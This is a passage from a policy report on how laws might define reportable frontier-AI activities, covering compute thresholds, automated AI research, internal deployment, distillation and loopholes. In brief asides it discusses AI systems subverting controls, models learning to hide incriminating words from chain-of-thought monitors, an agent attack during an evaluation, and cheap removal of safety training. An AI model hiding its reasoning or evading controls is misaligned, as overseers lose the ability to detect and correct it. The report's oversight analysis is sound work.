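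The executive order based reporting on technical conditions rather than its broad definition. It told the Commerce Department to write those conditions and applied compute thresholds until the department had done so. The department never finished its rule, so the interim thresholds were the only reporting test that applied. They also covered models that the broad definition probably missed, such as those trained mainly on genetic sequences. These models have narrow data and uses, but the order set a lower compute threshold for them.

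### The criteria in Annex XIII

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose model belongs in the systemic-risk category even if it falls below the compute threshold. The European Commission decides this, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

| Criterion in Annex XIII | When it is known |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Planning |
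| Quality or size of the dataset | Planning |
| Training compute | Planning, as an estimate |
| Types of input and output, such as text or biological sequences | Planning |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | Mostly after training |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed high at 10,000 registered business users | After release |
| Number of registered end users | After release |

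Autonomy and access to tools have the clearest causal link to the risks of automated research. The Annex mentions both under evaluations of the finished model, although a developer decides on tools much earlier. The two criteria about users are nearly useless for internal deployment, where a few hundred employees may run a system that can rewrite the company's training code. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* treats deployment context as a useful sign of the kind of risk a model poses, but usually not enough to define a category by itself.

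The Annex gives no weights and only one cut-off figure, so a developer cannot use it to work out whether its model qualifies. Its criteria suit an authority that already has information about the model and wants to weigh all of it. They would be a poor trigger for a first report, because the Commission needs information about a model before it can apply them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe the same circular problem for internal systems, where oversight requires information that only oversight could compel.

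*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* suggests using what people know about a model as a criterion, which neither legal list does. The precedent is the US Toxic Substances Control Act, under which a chemical counts as new if it is missing from the Environmental Protection Agency's inventory. An AI authority could keep a similar inventory of training methods and require a report on anything not in it. Methods would stop being reportable as officials came to understand them. It would be difficult to decide when two methods are the same, because every frontier run differs somewhat from the last, and British tax promoters found it easy to claim that their schemes weren't new.

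### Automated AI research

Nearly every AI company uses AI to develop AI, so that fact alone would not distinguish reportable activities from others. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that AI generates half of the new code at Google. They divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Automation can range from asking a model for hypotheses to having teams of AI systems do all of this work.

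A usable feature has to identify the point at which people stop making the decisions. One candidate is that an AI system can start a training run without a person approving that specific run. A company can check whether this is true from its permission settings, on the day it changes them, without estimating how much of its research is automated.

Automating AI research could plausibly increase risk, but this is not settled, and reports would supply some of the missing evidence. According to Chan and colleagues, automation may speed up dangerous capabilities more than the defences against them, and it may widen the "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. But both effects could also go the other way. AI agents leave detailed logs that are easier to audit than human work, and researchers who no longer write routine code have more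 time to check results, though they may also use that time to build stronger models.

A company that gave up automation to avoid reporting would be at a serious disadvantage to competitors that kept theirs, but it could easily add a person who clicks "approve" instead. Automation therefore works as a reporting criterion only if the law also defines approval.

The most detailed attempt to do so is ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law that Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published in August 2026. It would test human oversight by four conditions:

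- People can and do intervene before an AI system's output enters the wider research process.
- The volume and speed of that output still allow a supervisor to assess each distinct action.
- The supervisor has enough information and resources to verify that the system is safe.
- Review procedures keep people in material control of autonomous decisions.

Developers would also report sampling rates, such as the share of autonomous outputs that a person examined. This is useful because an auditor can check the rate against the company's logs, whereas "material control" is a matter of opinion.

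The blueprint's timetable is modeled on the reports that listed American companies file for investors. Each developer would file every quarter, and again within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its research. The core figures would be auditable, including the share of compute used for autonomous work. Developers' own estimates, such as researcher hours saved, would only supplement them. Filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight. Developers would face penalties for knowingly false statements, but never for a truthful disclosure alone.

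ARI's blueprint would require quarterly reports from every developer above certain compute and spending thresholds, whether or not it had automated any research. Only the four-day filing depends on research automation, and the blueprint doesn't define which changes are "material." American courts have spent decades deciding what is material to an investor, but nobody has comparable experience with research automation. A company whose agents take over another tenth of its experiments each month might never consider a single month's change material.

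Chan and colleagues suggest four measures for confidential reports to governments: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI systems subvert controls, the distribution of compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labour. They warn that no single measure tracks automation well. All four are better suited to periodic reports than to triggering a report, because they change gradually or become known only afterwards. The lists of permissions they advise companies to keep would make a better trigger, since each change to a list has a date.

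### Internal deployment

According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), the model Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it.

A rule could require a report when a company starts using a model stronger than any it has released. This feature has a fairly good causal link to risk. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems often have weaker safeguards and wider permissions than public ones, including the ability to launch training runs. Companies also use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Because the model is unreleased, customers and outside researchers can't notice problems with it.

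"Stronger" is hard to define in this feature. The developer has to choose which tests to compare, and the new model may be better at programming but worse at something else. The start date can also be unclear. For example, Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late-stage training.

The usual definition of internal deployment covers only models that nobody outside the developer can use, so a model stops counting on the day of its release, even if it goes on doing the same work inside the company. Charnock and colleagues therefore reject this definition and would instead define internal deployment by "privileged tasks", meaning work that materially shapes the developer's research or infrastructure. Their list includes AI research, generating training data, evaluating models and maintaining core systems.

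This definition is better for automated research because it concerns what the model is doing. A strength comparison is still useful for addressing theft, since a stolen model that nobody outside its developer has studied may surprise the people it is used against. A drafter who wants to cover both dangers needs two features.

Privileged tasks are easy to identify, but every frontier developer has models doing them all the time, so the rule must also specify when to report. Charnock and colleagues propose a report every 90 days or after any significant change, whichever comes sooner. They base their definition of "significant" on Delaney and colleagues' proposal to require an update whenever something invalidates the developer's published safety case, its argument that the system is safe enough to use.

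A trigger based on the safety case fails the fourth test, because the developer must judge whether its own argument still holds. Charnock and colleagues partly correct this by asking for a report on every new privileged use, including those the developer thinks its existing safety case covers. They concede that new uses may be frequent and companies may rush their reports.

### What existing law requires on internal use

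SB 53 requires quarterly summaries on internal use, but a risk assessment triggers them, not the use itself. A large developer must summarise "any assessment of catastrophic risk" that it has made, and the statute, as published by Counsel Stack, lets it replace the three-month interval with another reasonable schedule. It is easy to check whether an assessment exists. But the developer has considerable control over what it assesses, and a summary need not include the underlying test results.

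Developers covered by SB 53 must also review their risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper found that New York's law uses the same word and that neither law defines it. Ten engineers running a thousand agents might or might not qualify, depending on whether "extensively" refers to the number of people or the number of agents. A federal bill they examined, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, has a larger gap, because its enforcement provisions apply only once a developer releases a system externally.

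The EU AI Act may cover internal deployment, but lawyers disagree about how far. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) sets out the arguments on both sides, which depend on the Act's distinction between a model and a system. A system is a model combined with the software, tools and permissions that let it act.

There is a strong case that the Act covers internal AI systems. It applies to a provider that puts a system into service, which it defines to include supplying the system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its European staff an internal research agent seems to do this.

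For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing them on the market. It excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before that point. An explanatory recital adds that the duties should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could therefore argue that the Act does not cover a research model until its release.

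Pistillo's main reply relies on the same recital, which treats a model as being on the market once the provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A model needs tools and permissions to do research, so using it for research normally means building it into a system. Pistillo also argues that it would be odd for the Act to cover internal systems with specialised models but not those with more capable general ones.

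Systems and models developed and used for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development" are also exempt. A developer might argue that this covers automated AI research. Pistillo reads the exemption more narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at products. On that reading, training a small model to study deception would be exempt, but running agents to improve the company's next commercial model would not.

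The narrow reading fits the words "sole purpose" better, but no court has ruled on it, and Pistillo calls the question open. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must describe, at a high level, how they intend to develop a model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI models, which is close to a feature-based report on automated research. This description is part of a document that developers file when they place a model on the market, so whether officials receive it for an internal model depends on how "sole purpose" is read. A statute that named automated research as a reportable activity would avoid the dispute.

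### Training on long tasks with live tools

Some reinforcement learning tasks now involve hours of work with a web browser or a command line. If the tools are live, the model's actions reach real websites and servers instead of a simulation.

Live access to outside systems is easy to observe because the training configuration lists the tools and network routes before the run begins. It leads directly to risk because a model that is still learning will try things nobody intended, and with live access those actions affect other people's systems. A long task also lets the model take many more steps before a person looks at the result. The attack on Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, not a training run, but it shows how much agents with outside access can do over three days.

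A developer could remove this feature from a training run by using saved copies of websites instead of the live internet. That would make the model somewhat worse at handling the real internet, but it would also remove most of the danger, so this way of avoiding the reporting criterion should not concern the authority.

The definition should specify what "live" means, because many training environments block the open internet but let a model download software packages through a filter. A drafter could define it by whether the model can send data to any computer the developer doesn't control, which an engineer can check in the network settings. "Long" also needs a figure, such as more than an hour without human review, though any figure would be partly arbitrary.

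### Training that makes reasoning harder to read

Many current models write out their reasoning in words, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People and monitoring software can read this reasoning and sometimes catch a model planning something it shouldn't. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warns that competition may push developers towards more efficient designs with no readable reasoning.

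Unreadable reasoning takes away one way of noticing harm in time, though it does not itself cause harm. If a design with unreadable reasoning is much more efficient, a developer will prefer to file a report. If the gain is small, the developer may keep the readable design, which is a good result.

Harder-to-read reasoning is too vague a trigger for reporting, so a rule would have to list particular changes. One is a design in which the model passes numbers instead of words from step to step. Another is a scoring rule that penalises the content of the reasoning, since a model might then learn to leave out incriminating words without changing what it does. Engineers make both changes deliberately and can point to them in the code.

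A list of deliberate changes would miss gradual drift. During long training, a model's reasoning could shrink into abbreviations that only the model can use, without anyone intending it. Detecting this requires repeatedly testing whether people can still follow the text. Charnock and colleagues include such tests among the results they want developers to disclose, and it would be better to include them in quarterly reports than to use them as a trigger for reporting.

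### Distillation and biological data

Compute thresholds can miss distilled models, so distillation is a natural candidate for a reportable feature. A developer normally knows whether it has trained on another model's outputs, though it may not if the text came from a data supplier or the open web, where AI-written pages are now common.

The risk from distillation depends on the teacher model and on which of its outputs are used for training. A homework app trained on a frontier model's explanations of algebra is harmless. A small model trained on the outputs of a helpful-only version could acquire abilities that safeguards block in the public version. The feature "distillation from a frontier model" would cover both. A narrower feature, distillation from a model that the company has not released or whose safeguards it has removed, would exclude the homework app.

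Reports should disclose distillation even where it is too common to trigger one. Charnock and colleagues want developers to say whether an internal model is a distilled or fine-tuned variant of a public one. Outsiders could then infer what safety training the internal model probably received, and trace unwanted behaviour from one generation of models to the next.

A training run could be reportable if its dataset contains biological sequences. Developers know whether a dataset contains them, and no one can build a model to design proteins or genomes unless they have such data. This feature is strongly linked to the risk of biological weapons but to few other risks. Most models of this kind are used in medicine.

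Executive Order 14110 applied its lower threshold to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A developer could avoid that threshold by adding enough ordinary text to bring the biological share below half, and the model might be no less capable. A rule based on the absolute amount of biological data would be harder to avoid this way. Limiting the rule to a specific kind of data, such as the genomes of viruses that infect people, would also exempt most medical models.

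| Feature | Observable in time | Link to risk | Costly to drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research without human approval | Yes | Plausible, net effect unknown | Yes, if nominal approval doesn't count |
| Internal use of a model stronger than any released | Only after testing | Fairly strong | Yes, until release |
| Long training tasks with live tools | Yes | Strong | Partly, but dropping it removes most of the danger |
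| Less readable reasoning | Yes for deliberate changes, no for drift | Indirect | Depends on the efficiency gain |
| Distillation from a frontier model | Usually | Varies with teacher and subject | Yes |
| Biological sequence data | Yes | Strong for one kind of risk | Yes, if mixing in other data doesn't help |

A developer can check for any of these features without predicting harm, as long as the rule names specific facts. The ratings are judgements based on how each feature works, and experience with real reports could change them.

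### One clause, three versions

The choice between outcomes, thresholds and features is easier to judge in an actual clause. Suppose a legislature wants to hear about automated AI research from the hypothetical developer described earlier, which in March is still planning its training run. A clause based on outcomes might read:

> A developer must report any use of AI in AI research that has caused, or could reasonably be expected to cause, a dangerous acceleration of AI development or a loss of human control over it.

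The company must decide what counts as dangerous, what speed of development to compare with, and how likely the result has to be. It can honestly conclude that it expects no such result and file nothing.

A threshold removes those forecasts:

> A developer must report within ten days after any month in which autonomous AI systems used more than 20% of its research compute.

This version leaves less to judgement, but it still requires a decision about which computation counts. Suppose running the agents takes 3% of the company's research compute and the experiments they launch take another 30%. The company is far below the threshold if only the agents' own computation counts, but it must report if the experiments count too, because the total is then 33%. ARI's measure, the share of compute devoted to autonomous work, requires the same decision. The company must also decide when a system is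 autonomous, and its report arrives after the month is over.

A clause based on features would ask about permissions:

> A developer must report before it lets an AI system do any of the following without a person approving the particular action: start a training run; change the data, code or scoring rules used to train another model; or change any AI system's permissions or monitoring. Approval counts only if the person can refuse and has enough time and information to judge the action.

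The company can apply this clause in March without estimating how much faster the research will go. Its existing model will write exercises for the new one, which changes the training data, so the company must report unless a person approves the exercises. It must also report before it lets the new model start training runs unsupervised.

The words "particular action" and "enough time" still require judgement. An employee who approves 400 training runs in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, which may be enough for routine repeats but far too little for a new method. A five-minute test on one chip is also literally a training run, so the clause probably needs a minimum size. The clause applies when the company grants a permission, so it requires no further report when the number of agents with that permission grows from ten to ten thousand, whereas the threshold version would eventually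 require one.

Someone has to settle these points after the law passes. If the law is a federal statute, Congress would do well to name an agency and expressly authorise it to define terms such as "approval". Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* concludes that an express power to define a particular term should survive that change, while a power an agency merely infers from the statute is much easier to challenge.

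## When does a feature-based definition catch too much?

A doctoral student who lets a coding agent start small experiments overnight would have to file a report under the feature-based clause on automated research, just as OpenAI would. A three-person start-up that trains an open model to fill in insurance forms on live websites would fall under a clause on long training tasks with live tools. Both projects have a listed feature, but a government has little reason to know about either. The definition catches them because it covers methods, which spread faster than the money and chips that make some uses of them dangerous.

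### How frontier methods reach small developers

A small developer can now use these methods without inventing or programming them. Hugging Face offers one free library for training language models with reinforcement learning and another for building agents, and it rents out graphics chips from $0.60 an hour.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. It recorded the training methods of 2,875 heavily downloaded models, which account for about half of all downloads. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback rose from 0.1% of downloads in the years up to 2022 to 4.1% in 2025. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adapts a model with less computing power by training only a small part of it, rose from 0.7% to 8.8%. Over the same period, companies' models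 fell from 69% to 37% of downloads, while those of unaffiliated individuals rose from 17% to 39%.

These figures measure how many people use the resulting models, not how many developers train with each method. A few popular releases from large companies such as DeepSeek could explain much of the rise in reinforcement learning. The sample also leaves out nearly all of the 1.88 million models on the site.

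Distillation did not become more popular over the period, but Longpre and colleagues note that reinforcement learning and instruction tuning often use a larger "teacher" model. A clause that defines distillation as training on another model's outputs would therefore cover many projects that nobody labels as distillation.

The evidence is clearest for the adaptation of open models. A 2026 Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 models derived from Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers added another 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of that year. If every adaptation were reportable, this one family would produce about 70,000 notices a year. Some of these models are only compressed copies. Their makers live in many countries, so no single authority would receive all the notices, but even a tenth of them would be a lot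 for a small office.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that developers in one country carry out 10,000 training runs and deployments in a year, and that the authority has good reason to want to know about 50 of them. A listed feature is present in 45 of those 50 and in 5% of the other 9,950.

The authority receives 45 useful reports and about 498 useless ones, so only about 8% are useful. The feature excludes 95% of the harmless activities, but there are so many that the remaining 5% far outnumber the important cases.

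Now suppose the legislature adds a compute floor, an amount of training compute below which nobody has to report. The floor removes 95% of the useless reports but also five useful ones. The authority is left with 40 useful reports and about 25 useless ones, so the useful share rises to about 62%.

| Definition | Reports | Important activities reported | Important activities missed | Useful share |
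|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature alone | 543 | 45 | 5 | 8% |
| Feature with compute floor | 65 | 40 | 10 | 62% |
| Feature alone, after the method spreads to 20% of harmless activities | 2,035 | 45 | 5 | 2% |

The floor doubles the number of important activities that the authority never hears about, from five to ten. The additional five are small runs, such as one that produces a distilled model with dangerous skills, and are unlikely to be typical. Legislatures add features to a compute threshold largely to learn about runs like these.

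Whether the floor is worth having depends on how many reports officials can read. It removes about 478 reports, of which five, or about one in 96, are useful. In the invented example used earlier, each report costs $100,000 and timely knowledge of an important activity is worth $20 million, so reporting is worth its cost if more than one report in 200 is useful. At those figures, the floor would save about $48 million in reporting costs but lose information worth $100 million.

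That calculation assumes that officials read every report. If they can read only 100 a year and pick them at random, they will see about eight useful ones without the floor and all 40 with it. They will see more under the wider rule only if they can read at least 483 of its 543 reports.

### What unnecessary reports cost

The most obvious problem is that reports go unread, which tax and banking authorities already know. An AI authority would have few people who can judge a training plan, and reviewing harmless plans would leave them less time for the rest.

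Over-inclusion also burdens developers. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado calls it a "compliance tax" on companies whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk. She adds that it blurs the line between frontier models and the much larger number of merely capable ones. Her complaint covers audits and risk frameworks as well as reports, so it applies less strongly to a law that requires only a report.

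Much of the burden falls on people who never file a report, because they still have to find out whether the rule covers them. If each check takes two hours, checking the 9,457 activities that turn out not to be reportable takes about 19,000 hours. The 498 unnecessary reports would take about 10,700 hours if each took 21.5 hours, the IRS's estimate for the tax form. A precise list of features keeps the checking short, even when the list is too broad.

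*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that rules of this kind often burden small companies most. The paper is about "downstream" developers, who modify models made by others. Some might leave the market or never enter it, and others might ignore the rule because they can't afford to comply or don't expect anyone to check. If thousands of small developers fail to report, the authority can no longer treat a missing report as a warning sign.

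Reporting also gathers sensitive information in one place. In the worked example, the government would hold about 498 files that it had no good reason to collect. Each might describe an unreleased product, a training method or a company's security settings, and a start-up's training method may be most of what it owns. A thief who broke into the authority's system could take all the files at once instead of attacking hundreds of developers separately.

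### The case for a broad definition

Supporters of a broad definition can reply that the first report could be short. A developer could give the feature, the purpose, the approximate compute and a contact person in half an hour. The 498 unnecessary notices would then take about 250 hours a year in total, which is little work in return for learning of 45 important activities.

They can also argue that nobody knows yet which activities will matter, and that an authority that hears only about known dangers is poorly equipped to notice new ones. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that regulators could learn from light duties such as registration who the downstream developers are and whether stricter rules are necessary.

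The argument from cost is convincing as long as the notice is short and contains nothing worth stealing. The argument from unforeseen risk is weaker, because an official can learn little from a four-line form about a danger nobody has thought of. An authority could learn more about how methods are spreading by requesting full reports from a random tenth of the activities below the floor. In the worked example, this would produce 48 reports a year, which would give a fair picture of what small developers do but would probably include none of the five important activities that the floor removed.

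### Ways to narrow the definition

A size floor can use compute, revenue or head count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests using head count or revenue where lawmakers want to protect start-ups, which may lack the staff to comply. But head count is a poor measure for automated research, because a company that replaces researchers with agents needs fewer employees. A revenue floor would miss a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell yet.

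A law can set different floors for different activities. The California report describes a US Clean Air Act permit programme that applies to listed kinds of plant at 100 tons of pollutant a year and to all others at 250 tons. An AI law could similarly set a much lower floor for training on the genomes of dangerous viruses than for training with a web browser. This would catch some of the cases that a single floor misses, provided the drafter knows which features deserve a lower floor.

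A compute floor also excludes fewer models each year. According to Maldonado, the first model to pass 10^26 operations was Grok 3, in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects 81 such models by the end of 2028, and 165 above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Maldonado cites a projection by Epoch AI of more than 200 above 10^26 by 2030. This growth worries people who want the threshold alone to identify frontier models. It matters less if a model must also have a listed feature, since only some of the 81 would have one.

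New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models and had a floor of $100 million in compute costs. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions. This spared small developers who distil from larger models, but the law now covers a distilled model only if it exceeds the general compute threshold.

Requiring two features together also narrows a definition. Schuett criticised the EU's 2021 draft AI Act for accepting any one technique from a long list, because a recruiting tool built on simple statistics would count the same as one built on supervised learning. In the worked example, suppose that 80% of the important activities with the first feature also have a second, but only 10% of the harmless ones do. The authority would then receive 36 useful reports and about 50 useless ones, so 42% of reports would be useful, and it would miss 14 important activities.

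The gain from requiring both features depends on their being fairly independent. Developers who give their agents live tools also tend to give them long tasks, so requiring both might exclude very little. If 60% of the harmless activities with the first feature also had the second, the useful share would be only 11%, and the authority would still miss 14 important activities.

A third option is to exempt models that are plainly harmless. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech. The model produces text and exceeds the 10^23 FLOP threshold, but the Commission does not treat it as general-purpose because it does only one narrow task. A developer can apply such an exemption without asking anyone.

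The EU's procedure for models with systemic risk is slower. A developer can contest the classification in its notice, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the extra duties apply until the Commission tells the developer it has accepted the argument. Contesting a simple reporting duty this way could easily take longer than writing the report.

A hasty exemption for narrow models could cover some that may not be harmless, such as a model that designs proteins. An exemption should therefore name particular uses, such as transcription or weather forecasting, and lapse if the developer retrains the model for something else.

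An authority can also ask for a short notice from everyone and a full report from a few. The EU already does something like this with technical documentation, which providers of general-purpose models must keep up to date but hand over only on request. The sensitive details stay with the developer until an official has a reason to see them, but the developer still has to do the work of writing the documentation in case somebody asks.

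A system of short notices excludes no activity at the start, so it misses an important one only when an official reads the notice and sees nothing unusual. In the worked example, short notices do better than the compute floor only if officials can recognise more than 40 of the 45 important activities from a few lines each. That is a lot to expect of a new authority, and the form would have to ask for the facts that distinguish those activities, such as whether an agent can reach outside systems.

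### The European one-third rule

In the EU, someone who adapts another company's model could in principle become the legal provider of a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the threshold is 10^24 FLOP.

A modifier that doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model, and can't estimate it, uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is an ordinary general-purpose model. The draft guidelines were stricter for ordinary models, with a line at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. That figure rose because the Commission raised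 its general-purpose threshold tenfold after the consultation. The Commission had noticed that, among its examples, the models below the new threshold came from academics and non-profit groups that had trained them only for research.

A modifier that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier also takes on the duties for systemic-risk models and must notify the Commission.

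The Commission chose a proportion because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. A fixed figure would cover routine work on very large models and miss thorough retraining of small ones. But a third of a small model's training compute can be very little. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a 10^26 FLOP training run at about $100 million. At that price, a third of the compute used to train a model just above the general-purpose threshold costs around $33,000, which a university project could afford.

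The fallback figures can also give similar modifiers very different limits. If a company trained its model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and published the number, a modifier could use up to 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP without becoming a provider. If the company kept the number secret and nobody could estimate it, the limit would be one-fiftieth of that.

The rule protects small developers well. The Commission says that few modifications may meet the criterion at present, and Williams and colleagues report that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training. The rule is much less useful as a test of danger, because modifications far below the one-third threshold can make a model less safe. Researchers have cheaply removed a model's safety training while leaving most of its abilities intact, and fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken safeguards by accident.

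Some very effective training would fall below the threshold. The reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. If another company had done that work, it would not have counted as a provider under the EU's criterion.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* proposes a threshold of 15% and would require anyone who crosses it to report. The R1-Zero training would have been reportable under that rule. The proposal also counts several rounds of fine-tuning together, which matters because several developers often modify a model in turn. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found large family trees of models fine-tuned from one another. If four developers in turn each add a tenth of the original compute, the last model has received more than a third in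 total, but none of the four has crossed the EU's threshold. Adding up the rounds would help only if each developer knew what the others had done.

Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases of downstream modifications causing concrete harm, perhaps because the connection is so hard to prove. That is a reason not to impose a provider's full duties on most modifiers, but a weaker reason to exempt them from filing a short notice, at least for changes that a drafter can name, such as removing a systemic-risk model's safeguards or fine-tuning it on data about biological weapons. Someone who made either change in order to commit a crime would not file a notice, so most reports would come from security companies and researchers. To address criminal modifiers, Williams and colleagues look first to the original developer, who can restrict what customers change through its own service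 but has little control once it has published the weights.

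## How can a developer stay outside the definition?

Lawyers at a frontier company will read a reporting rule closely, and they may find that a modest change to a project takes it outside the definition. Whether the company makes the change depends on what it would lose. Few developers would weaken a model that cost $100 million to train to avoid a report that costs $100,000. They are more likely to make changes that leave the model as good as before, such as moving the work to a different subsidiary, or to use efficient techniques they wanted anyway.

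In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) study conduct that follows the letter of the EU AI Act but defeats its purpose and saves the company money. They call it "avoision" because it lies close to the line between avoidance and evasion. It counts as avoidance in this report because it is lawful. The Act is so new that they found few documented cases, so most of their cases are predictions backed by examples from other fields.

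### More capability for less training compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, written while Executive Order 14110 was still in force, examines four techniques that let a developer build a stronger model than its training compute suggests. It proposes a remedy for each.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed US rule | Proposed EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fine-tuning | Detectable gain from about 15% more compute | Count it towards 10^26 if above 15% | Act already counts it |
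| Reuse of an existing model | Up to 10 times less compute | Threshold of 10^25 | Threshold of 10^24 |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% less compute | Threshold of 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious | Threshold of 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
| Extra inference | About 100 times less training compute | Add the equivalent training compute | Add the equivalent training compute |

The executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. A developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuned it with another 2 × 10^25 and argued that it had never crossed 10^26. The proposed 15% cut-off comes from research on how prediction error falls as compute grows. Increasing compute by 14.4% lowers the error by about 2%, the smallest change that the paper treats as statistically reliable. But the paper also cites a method that greatly improved performance on some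 tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute, well below the cut-off.

Reuse includes distillation and two related methods from reinforcement learning. In "kickstarting", a trained system demonstrates a task to a student system that may eventually outperform it. One experiment needed about a tenth as many training steps as training from scratch. "Reincarnation" uses earlier trained systems to speed up the training of a new one. It reduced training by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new system only had to match the old one, and by a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to do better.

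The tenfold figure for reuse is a rough ceiling. Distillation saved 60% of the compute in one set of experiments, while another model needed a fiftieth of the compute. A threshold ten times lower would therefore be too strict for some distilled models and too lenient for others. According to the paper, most of these experiments were not designed to measure savings.

Model expansion adds untrained parameters to a trained model and then trains the larger version, which learns faster because part of it already works. The lower thresholds correspond to savings of about one half and three quarters.

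The paper estimates that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute on each request can replace about 99% of the training compute. By that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 operations would be equivalent to one trained with 10^26 if it used a thousand times the usual compute per request. In mathematics and programming, the possible savings in training compute are larger, a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, but they require 100,000 to a million times more compute per request. That expense makes the technique unattractive for a product with millions of users, but less so for a company running a few important research tasks internally.

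Lower thresholds for particular techniques also give developers a reason to dispute which technique they used. If "reuse" lowers the threshold tenfold, a developer whose model took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train has to know whether a little AI-written text in the training data counts as reuse. The rule would need a minimum share, such as 5% of the training data, and some developers would then stay just below it.

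### Modified models and distilled models

California, New York and Illinois have since closed the fine-tuning gap by counting all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, with no 15% minimum. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) warns developers that this training could push a model over the threshold even if the original run did not. The states' wording probably covers expansion too, since New York's text includes "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

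A developer may be able to stay below the compute threshold by distilling a model instead of modifying it. Fine-tuning or enlarging a model modifies it, so the earlier compute carries over. A distilled student model often starts with fresh parameters and learns from text that a larger teacher model generated. This doesn't modify the teacher, so the student's compute count can start from zero. Maldonado groups distillation with pruning, which removes parameters from a model, because both produce smaller models that inherit much of a larger one's behaviour. Under the state laws, a pruned frontier model probably stays above the threshold, while a model distilled from a frontier model may fall below it.

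Casper and colleagues show this gap with DeepSeek-V3, whose developer had not published the teacher's costs, so an outsider could not have added them to the student's. A rule that counts teachers therefore also needs to make developers disclose what the teachers cost or how much compute they used.

New York briefly had a clause on distilled models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) treated a model as a frontier model if its developer made it by "knowledge distillation" from a model above the main threshold and spent more than $5 million on computing. It defined distillation as a "supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

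Almost every part of that definition left a gap:

- "Supervised learning" arguably excluded reinforcement learning in which the frontier model scores the student's attempts.
- "Smaller" excluded a student of the same size.
- "Similar or equivalent capabilities" excluded a student that had learned only the teacher's hacking skills.
- The teacher had to exceed the main threshold itself, so a model distilled from a distilled model was outside the clause.
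- The $5 million covered only the "final training run", which left out earlier runs and probably the cost of generating the teacher's text.

A better version would cover any model trained on outputs or scores from a frontier model, either directly or through intermediate models trained the same way. It would also cover the homework app from the earlier example, so it would need a narrower list of teacher models or subjects.

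The distillation clause applied to few small companies, because the act's duties fell only on a "large developer" that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that this spending test narrowed the clause's reach. The clause mattered mainly for distilled models made by large companies, which often sell smaller versions of their best systems.

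On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments that removed the clause. Suppose a large company now trains a frontier model, keeps it for internal use and sells a distilled version that falls below the threshold. The company owes no transparency report for the original model, because it has not deployed that model, or for the distilled one, because it is not a frontier model. The company must still send the state summaries of any catastrophic risks it has assessed in its internal use of the original model. But it may not have to report a serious incident caused by the distilled model.

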